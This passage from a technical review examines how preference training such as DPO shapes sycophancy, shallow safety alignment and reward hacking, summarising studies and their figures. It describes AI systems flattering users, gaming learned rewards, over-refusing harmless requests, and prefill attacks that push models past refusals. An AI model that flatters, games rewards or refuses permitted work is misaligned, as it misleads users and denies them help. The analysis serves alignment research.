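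Next, the researchers looked for pairs in which the difference in the model's internal activations between the two answers resembled the change DPO caused on the test questions. Removing up to 60,000 of these pairs had little effect. In an earlier study, removing 30,000 pairs found with the same technique reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

They also ranked the Qwen pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's own training settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made a model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

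The amount of data mattered more than how the pairs were selected. The rate of abandoned answers was 14.3% after training on 10,000 random Qwen pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. The share of pairs for which the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability rose similarly. The researchers report no margins or gradient weights, but a model that is learning to rank its training pairs must be receiving a gradient. The same updates that taught the model this ranking also made it more sycophantic.

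The researchers recommend that developers use teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which could mean having a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

### How much sycophancy comes from earlier stages

Preference training may be responsible for less of the problem than the OLMo 3 result suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, after each stage of training. They used three benchmarks:

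- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine under increasingly elaborate rebuttals.
- The Perez benchmark measures agreement with opinions that the user has stated.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users who ask for advice and accepting their version of events.

Each cell in the table shows the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final model.

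| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Perez | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest single increase after supervised fine-tuning came from OLMo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which added 11.7 points on the Perez benchmark.

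DPO added only 3.3 points to OLMo 3's SycEval score, compared with 19 points in the Stanford and Columbia test. The results are compatible because the tests apply different kinds of pressure. SycEval's rebuttals can propose another answer and cite reasons and sources for it. Before DPO, OLMo 3 already gave in to these rebuttals most of the time. The model's response to challenges that named a wrong option had not worsened either. DPO seems mainly to have made the model yield to objections that offer no alternative.

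Yang, Zehr and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activations when it agreed and disagreed with a user's opinion, and used the difference to score examples from each training stage. Preference data and fine-tuning data had similar average scores, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

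This part of the evidence is weaker. High-scoring texts often contained words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the score may partly reflect a cheerful tone. Other models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and their own preference training may have made them sycophantic.

The study's results bear on margins, gradient weights and reward gaps, although it measures none of them. If a model is already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, it will probably favour the wrong answer in many of the pairs that a developer writes to correct it. On these pessimistic pairs, DPO can lose its signal too early. Whether it does depends on how many nats the model favours agreement by, which cannot be worked out from a sycophancy rate alone.

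### Keeping sycophancy out of the preference margin

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to prevent OLMo 3's increase in sycophancy without changing the preference data. They first averaged the model's activations over sycophantic replies and, separately, over non-sycophantic ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, along which activations shift when the model is sycophantic.

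They then added a penalty to DPO's loss:

total loss = DPO loss + λ × average of [(∇s · v)(z · v)]²

Here z is the activation at one layer, s is the preference margin, and ∇s is the gradient of the margin with respect to z. The factor ∇s · v measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved along the sycophancy direction v, and z · v measures how far along that direction the activation already lies. If the margin were a linear function of the activation, the penalty would be zero only when sycophancy had no influence on the margin. The model can still represent sycophancy, but training discourages it from using that information to separate chosen from rejected answers.

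With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept nearly all of DPO's improvement on six benchmarks of general ability, while its sycophancy stayed close to its pre-DPO level. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1.

Other remedies reduced sycophancy but also reduced capability, much as a lower learning rate would. These included filtering the data, adjusting the reward for individual examples, and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default. Fel and colleagues suspect that such methods need examples in which the behaviour is visible, but a judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs. Some other versions of their penalty also failed, so success depended on how they measured the margin's reliance on sycophancy.

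A penalty on internal activations could make sycophancy harder to detect without removing it, so Fel and colleagues checked how well the original direction still distinguished sycophantic replies. Its AUROC, the probability that a random sycophantic reply scores above a random non-sycophantic one, fell from 0.981 to 0.931. The representation had shifted a little, but a newly fitted linear probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

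The study tracks the DPO loss and penalises one property of the margin's gradient, but it does not report DPO's gradient weight. Its result still makes a lost training signal an unlikely cause of the original increase in sycophancy. The remedy that worked kept the same preference pairs and changed what the model learned from them, without strengthening DPO's training signal on any pair. It was designed to prevent a new increase, so it would not by itself remove sycophancy that a model had already acquired in earlier training stages.

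### Training directly on corrections

Even a small DPO run can have a large effect when the pairs contrast a correction with agreement. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 1,000 pairs built from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In each prompt, the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is correct. The chosen reply corrects the answer if it is wrong and agrees if it is right, while the rejected reply does the opposite. Including both kinds of prompt keeps the model from learning to always disagree.

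Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% on Mistral and from 52% to 28% on Gemma. The training used β = 0.1, made two passes through the data and changed only a small set of added parameters. If these rates come from the held-out set of 50 questions, the 2% for Mistral is a single sycophantic answer.

Pandey also ran a sham version of the training, with the same prompts but the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random. The sham run was a control for a different question, whether DPO changes the model's internal signal that a statement is false. Pandey trained a probe to recognise false claims in the sycophancy prompts and tested it on plain true and false statements.

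| Model | AUROC before DPO | After anti-sycophancy DPO | After sham DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The probe worked about equally well in all three conditions, although it was never very accurate on Gemma. The models' behaviour had therefore changed much more than their internal signal for falsehood. Pandey gives no sycophancy rate for the sham runs, so we cannot tell from them how much of the fall came from the labels. It seems unlikely that random labels would have reduced Mistral's rate from 28% to 2%, but Pandey could easily have reported the comparison.

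Other experiments in the paper suggest that sycophantic models have often detected the user's error but fail to act on it. Across 12 open models, many of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that responded most to a false statement also responded most to a mistaken user. Disabling these shared heads in Gemma raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging plain statements. If the model already detects the error, preference training only has to change how it uses that information, which may be why 1,000 pairs were enough for Mistral.

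Pandey did not record margins or gradient weights. The replies were short, so Mistral and Gemma probably did not favour agreement by the tens of nats that would make DPO stop early at β = 0.1. That could explain why plain DPO worked so well on Mistral, but not Gemma's remaining 28%. Saturation, too little training or poor generalisation to new questions could each have produced that rate.

The choice of preference pairs mattered more in these experiments than the choice of algorithm. Zephyr-7B, made from Mistral-7B using DPO on general preference data, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B. When training targeted sycophancy directly, TD-DPO, position-aware NPO and the truth-serum reward reduced it on at least some models.

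### A saturated loss that worked once and failed once

The only published margins come from a comparison method in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. The study concerns personal advice, where nobody can look up the right answer. Its main measure is the endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that endorse what the user did, out of those that explicitly endorse or criticise it.

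For the comparison, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt from Qwen3-8B, and a judge model labelled each answer by its attitude to the user's action. On general advice questions, they marked an answer as chosen if its label matched that of a human reply to the same question, and as rejected otherwise. On prompts where users said they intended to cause harm, the chosen answers were always critical. The researchers then trained with DPO for three passes through the data.

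They report the reward margin, which is z in the DPO loss. The average loss also caps the average gradient weight, which the table gives as a fraction of β.

| Epoch | Advice: average z | Advice: gradient weight | Harmful intentions: average z | Harmful intentions: gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | at most 0.38 | 4.28 | at most 0.23 |
| 2 | 7.17 | at most 0.024 | 10.92 | at most 0.016 |
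| 3 | 10.15 | at most 0.0004 | 13.59 | at most 0.0003 |

Both runs saturated almost completely, but only one reduced the endorsement rate. On harmful intentions, the rate fell from 52.3% to 8.4%. On advice questions, it went from 82.6% to 89.4%, while the human rate was a little over 50%. The successful run had slightly less weight left, so a vanishing weight cannot explain the difference between the runs.

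Premature satisfaction also looks unlikely on most of the advice pairs. If this run used β = 0.1, as the study's main method did, training had moved the policy's margin by about 100 nats on average. The ranking would still be wrong only if the starting model had scored the rejected answer higher by more than that. Gaps this large can occur when one answer is much longer than the other, but they would have to be common to explain the result.

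A simpler explanation is that the model produced too few critical answers. Before training, only 11.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the advice questions took an explicit stance. About a sixth of those were critical, so roughly 2% of all answers criticised the user. If these were spread evenly over the prompts, a sample of ten would contain a critical answer only about 18% of the time, but an explicitly endorsing one 63% of the time. Many prompts with a critical human reply would then have yielded no pair that favoured criticism. Even if human replies endorsed and criticised equally often, pairs favouring explicit endorsement would have outnumbered pairs favouring explicit criticism by more than three to one. The harmful prompts did not have this problem because every pair favoured criticism.

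This calculation is inferred from the published rates, and the researchers do not report how many pairs of each kind they obtained. But it fits their finding that training changed which advice answers endorsed the user without lowering the overall rate of endorsement. The model did learn from its pairs, and it may have learned from them to endorse the user.

### Asking who else is affected

Pluralistic preference optimisation, or PlurPO, deals with the shortage directly. The model being trained does most of the work itself, in five steps:

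1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the user's action could affect and keeps the three most relevant.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. Some respond to the original prompt, some take the viewpoint of one of these people, and some respond to a version of the story that the model has retold from another person's point of view.
3. The frozen copy judges whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each answer.
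4. An answer that everyone accepts is chosen over one that somebody vetoes.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and the process repeats twice with new answers.

Across four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, PlurPO reduced the average gap between the models' endorsement rate and the human rate on advice questions from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Endorsement of harmful intentions fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. When the top-rated reply blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 75.0% of the time before training and 34.1% after.

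As Qwen3-8B improved, it also blamed more writers on the same forum whom the top-rated reply had cleared. The endorsement rate also leaves out neutral replies, which made up most of the model's answers to advice questions. This omission matters because a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained to be neutral rarely endorsed a harmful action openly, but often validated the user's feelings without addressing what the user planned to do.

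One part of the study gives some indirect support to the idea of lost gradient. PlurPO adds a supervised term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(z) − (α / length of y_w) × log π(y_w|x)

The gradient of the supervised term lacks the factor σ(−z), so the term keeps training the model after the DPO part has saturated. The researchers tried several values of α on Qwen3-8B, with a human endorsement rate of 52.7% as the target.

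| α | Endorsement rate | Replies in the voice of someone in the user's story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

With plain DPO, endorsement was about as high as in the untrained model, even though the pairs came from the same procedure. This is consistent with DPO saturating before the model's behaviour changed. But the extra term also counteracts likelihood displacement, which could equally explain the improvement. The published margins are for the comparison method, so they cannot be used to determine which explanation is right. Adding the same term to that method did not help, which suggests that extra pull towards the chosen answers cannot make up for badly selected pairs.

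When α was too large, the model increasingly answered as if it were one of the people in the story, for example by describing how the user had hurt its feelings. The researchers chose α = 0.5 and added a round of training that favoured replies in an assistant's voice.

### Grading instructions that reward agreement

Reinforcement learning can also teach agreement through the instructions given to a judge model. In the GRPO runs of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. The difference was 0.17 on a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Both effects are small, considering that the researchers had picked 20 values out of 3,602 as likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers.

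The experiment compares two sets of instructions, so it does not show whether suppressing a value made the model less sycophantic than it was before training. The selection step tested which kind of answer a judge would prefer, which is close to testing for a reward gap. But the main result is a difference in behaviour, not a measurement of the gap or gradient. It shows that changing the reward can change how sycophantic a small model is, and that explanation does not involve a lost training signal.

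How people use a model can matter more than these differences in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A model that resists false claims when the prompt has no user profile may therefore agree more often when the prompt includes one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

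The best-known case of a reward that favoured agreement in a commercial product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, after ChatGPT had become noticeably more flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

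The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and small-scale user tests. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI published no reward gaps, margins or gradients, but made-up numbers can illustrate how a second reward might have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 points below a correction, while the reward from user ratings scores it 1 point above. If the user ratings make up a share w of the total, the combined gap is

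−0.5 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 1.5w − 0.5

When w is 0.2, the gap is −0.2 and training still favours corrections, though less strongly than before. When w is 0.5, the gap is +0.25 and training favours agreement. The two answers tie only when w is exactly one third, so a developer who increases the weight of user ratings is much more likely to reverse the signal than to eliminate it.

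## The same loss of signal in safety training and reward hacking

Sycophancy is hard to train away partly because raters and reward models sometimes favour it. The labels are usually much clearer when a model helps with a dangerous request, but safety training still loses some of its signal after the first few tokens of the answer.

### Why refusal training mostly changes the first words

In some preference pairs, a user asks for help with something dangerous, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer complies. Training on these pairs makes a model likely to refuse, but it mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's answer. If an attacker gets the model past those tokens and into a harmful answer, the model often continues it. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

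*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) traces the problem to the size of the gradient at each position. Its condition, autoregressive consistency, holds when the model, before any safety training, gives every next token after some point in an answer a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. An answer that opens with an apology will then almost certainly continue as a refusal, and one that opens with instructions will continue with more of them.

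They prove that under this condition the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, both in supervised fine-tuning on refusals and at DPO's first step. A token that the model already expects gets little gradient, as in the antibiotics example with one differing word. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the token's own logit has a size of 0.01.

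DPO's gradient weight is still one half at this point, so the weak signal comes from the difference between the two answers' gradients. The first differing word keeps its full gradient however confident the model is, but later harmful tokens follow harmful text that the refusal does not contain. If the model is nearly certain of those later tokens, their gradient is close to zero and DPO barely lowers their probability.

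Real models meet the condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, but the researchers describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary text. At 0.5, a token's gradient on its own logit is still half the maximum. The average may combine near-certain tokens with uncertain ones, but it suggests that the gradient weakens at later positions without disappearing.

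Lyu and colleagues also prove that predictions late in the answer stay close to the original model's over many training steps, but the theorem requires a learning rate so small that the parameters cannot move far in total. It therefore does not rule out larger changes to these predictions during longer or more aggressive training.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for training that reduces expected harm. The gradient at each position equals the covariance between the expected harm of the answer and the gradient of the token's log-probability. Once the earlier text determines whether the answer is harmful, the next token cannot change the expected harm, so the covariance and therefore the gradient are zero. This resembles reinforcement learning on a group of answers with equal rewards.

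The data may also contribute. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the signal separating preferred from rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens. A model trained on such pairs could learn mostly about openings even if the gradient were equally strong at every token.

### Teaching a model to stop partway

If the model learns little from late refusal tokens, a developer can instead train it to refuse after harmful text has already begun. A refusal is unlikely there, so its first tokens get a large gradient. Lyu and colleagues compared fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary refusals, on refusals that follow a harmful opening, and on refusals that follow harmful text at varying points in the answer. In the third case, they chose the points where the current model most favoured continuing the harmful text.

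The table shows how often the model produced harmful output when the test placed 50 or 100 tokens of harmful text in its answer.

| Training | At the start, 50 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Later, 50 tokens | Later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Recovery at varying points | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

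Training on recovery from openings also helped when the harmful text came later, but much less than training at varying points. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Gemma-2-9b-it, training at varying points again worked far better for later text, but somewhat worse when the harmful text came first.

These results show that training on ordinary refusals does not teach a model to recover from a partly harmful answer. Small gradients may not be the reason, because ordinary refusal data contain no such answers. The results also don't test the prediction about DPO, because all three methods used supervised fine-tuning.

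Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had earlier argued that gradients weaken later in an answer. They compared the predictions of the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 at later ones. This shows where the models differ, but the later difference could be small because the preceding text leaves few likely next tokens for either model, rather than because gradients were weaker.

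Their remedy finds the tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned one in harmful contexts, and trains the aligned model to give them lower logits. After this training, attacks that start the model's answer with harmful text succeeded 14.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, down from 90.1%, and 44.3% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, down from 85.9%. Scores on MMLU changed by less than a point on all four models tested. The tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, so it is unclear why lowering their logits reduces harmful answers.

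Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, that models refuse without reasoning about why a request is harmful. Both explanations could be true, because a model could get little gradient late in an answer and also fail to recognise a disguised request at the start.

### Suan and the shape of the gradient

Safety training can also fail by making a model refuse harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) designed a loss called Suan to avoid this. They argue that training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum, so the form of the gradient matters more than where it would eventually lead. They object that DPO gives likely and unlikely pairs the same weight, which is exactly true at the first step.

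Suan combines two gradient terms. The first is

−σ(−policy margin − τ) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The weight depends on the policy's own margin, so premature satisfaction cannot occur. With τ set to 1, the weight is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −4, 0.27 for a tied pair and 0.002 for a pair with a margin of +5. Suan therefore gives almost no weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

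The second term, which Suan multiplies by its own β, is a sum over both answers:

[σ(log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))) − 1/2] × ∇ log π(y|x)

The bracket is zero when an answer is as likely as it was under the reference model, positive when it is more likely and negative when it is less likely. Each training step therefore pulls both answers back towards their original probabilities, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The bracket's absolute value never exceeds one half, so at β = 0.1 the pull is at most 0.05. If the two answers' log-probabilities could move independently, even a pair where the reference model favoured the wrong answer by 50 nats would end with a margin of about +2.

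Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, first on general instructions and then on about 27,000 safety pairs. They compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO. SafeDPO is a DPO variant that reverses a pair when only the rejected answer is safe and discards it when neither answer is. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | Refusals of harmless requests (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, 1–5 (AlpacaEval) |
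|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as DPO but refused about an eighth as many harmless requests. Many developers would prefer that balance, but it is a trade-off. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose τ using three of the benchmarks they report results on, while the other methods kept their published settings.

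Suan's weight may also explain some of its unsafe answers. The weight uses the log-probability of the whole answer, without adjusting for length. If a refusal has 20 tokens, a harmful answer has 200, and both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, the margin is +180 and the weight is practically zero, even though the model could still comply when it writes its own answer.

The experiment can't show that the gradient's shape matters more than the optimum, because Suan changes both. The premise is still plausible, because Chen and colleagues also found that most DPO-trained models end up far short of the ideal. Suan doesn't change how the gradient is distributed within an answer, so there is little reason to expect it to help a model stop partway through one. Cherednichenko and Klypa leave tests against adversarial attacks to future research.

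### When chance makes a bad answer look good

A stronger gradient is useful only if the label is right. In reward hacking, a policy exploits errors in the reward it learns from. This can happen in DPO too, because the preference labels define an implicit reward and some labels are wrong. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study errors that arise by chance on answers that rarely appear in a fixed dataset.

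Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose true reward is one point lower than the other's still wins 27% of their comparisons. Over hundreds of comparisons, the better answer would clearly come out ahead. If the two are compared only once, there is a 27% chance that the only vote in the data favours the worse answer.

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two results of such errors:

- Type I reward hacking occurs when a rare, bad answer wins by chance and training makes it more likely.
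- Type II reward hacking occurs when a rare, good answer loses by chance and training makes it less likely, which damages a model that was already good.

They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO are vulnerable to both types. For each type, they construct a problem with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. With at least 10% probability, the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best available by more than 0.15 in the first problem and 0.1 in the second. This holds for DPO at any β. Staying close to the reference model does not prevent Type I in their example, because the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, so a policy close to it still gives the bad answer a good deal of probability.

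Their remedy for Type I, POWER, adds a supervised term for the chosen answers and uses length-adjusted log-probabilities. It finds the best policy in the first problem if the supervised term is strong enough, but still fails in the second.

### Labels that fade on doubtful pairs

To deal with Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the gradient deliberately. They give each pair a label l that starts at 1 and changes during training. In a simplified model with a separate logit for each answer, let d be the winner's logit minus the loser's. If every label for the pair agrees, the push towards the winner is proportional to

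l − σ(d)

This is the same expression as the average push when raters disagree, with l in place of the share of raters. After each step, the label moves a fraction γ of the way towards σ(d), the value at which the push would be zero.

The policy and the label now move towards each other. On common pairs, the policy moves faster and learns the preference, but on rare pairs the label fades before the policy has moved far.

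Their equations give the end point for a pair that the policy starts out undecided about. Let R be the learning rate times the pair's share of the data, divided by γ. The final d satisfies

d = R × (1 − σ(d))

The policy ends up preferring the labelled winner with a probability of 50.1% when R is 0.01, 60% when R is 1 and 97% when R is 100. With a fixed label, this probability would approach 100% in every case, given enough training. KTO also ignores some doubtful labels, but only after the policy has moved away from them.

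In language-model data, almost every pair occurs only once, so counting exact repeats would class them all as rare. Dynamic labels can distinguish between pairs only if training on similar examples changes the policy. As with filtering out hard pairs, the labels on a few factual corrections in a mostly agreeable dataset might therefore fade as though they were noise.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested POWER with and without dynamic labels on Llama-3-8B in four settings. Dynamic labels raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points and the Arena-Hard score by 1.3 to 3.5 points. The gains are consistent, but these benchmarks do not show whether the labels that faded were wrong.

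### Later research on reward hacking

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO learns the wrong reward even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so chance is not the only cause. The outcome there depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. More labels of the same kind would not help, and a method designed to compensate for scarce data presumably would not either.

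Other researchers have continued to work on pessimism, which means assuming the worst about answers that the data barely cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are not pessimistic because they treat an estimated reward as exact. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N selection. Its reward model scored one long, incorrect mathematical answer above 99.8% of all answers, but a separate measure of unfamiliarity flagged it.

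Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more cautious DPO training can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value is more cautious, and then continued with reinforcement learning against a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking was 31 at the lowest β, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest. The evidence is weak, because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The measure also adds up the gap between learned and true reward only where it is positive, and the gap was negative for most of the training. β also set the strength of the penalty during reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

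### When a weak gradient is useful

A change to the loss can help with one failure and worsen another. The table covers methods that put more weight on pairs the policy ranks wrongly, as HyPO and Suan do.

| Failure | Typical problem | Effect of more weight on wrongly ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Raters or the reward model may favour agreement | Helps if the label favours accuracy, and otherwise teaches agreement faster |
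| Harmful compliance | Labels are clear, but the gradient is weak late in the answer | Makes refusals more likely, but does little to teach recovery |
| Reward hacking in offline data | A chance label favours the worse answer | Teaches the error faster |

In the last case, a vanishing gradient protects the model. A developer who sees a low weight on a pair therefore needs to know whether the pair's label is reliable before trying to raise the weight.

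Collecting more labels can help with chance errors, but not with mistakes that most raters share. If the better answer leads by one point of true reward, a single label is wrong 27% of the time, while three independent labels that all agree are wrong about 5% of the time.
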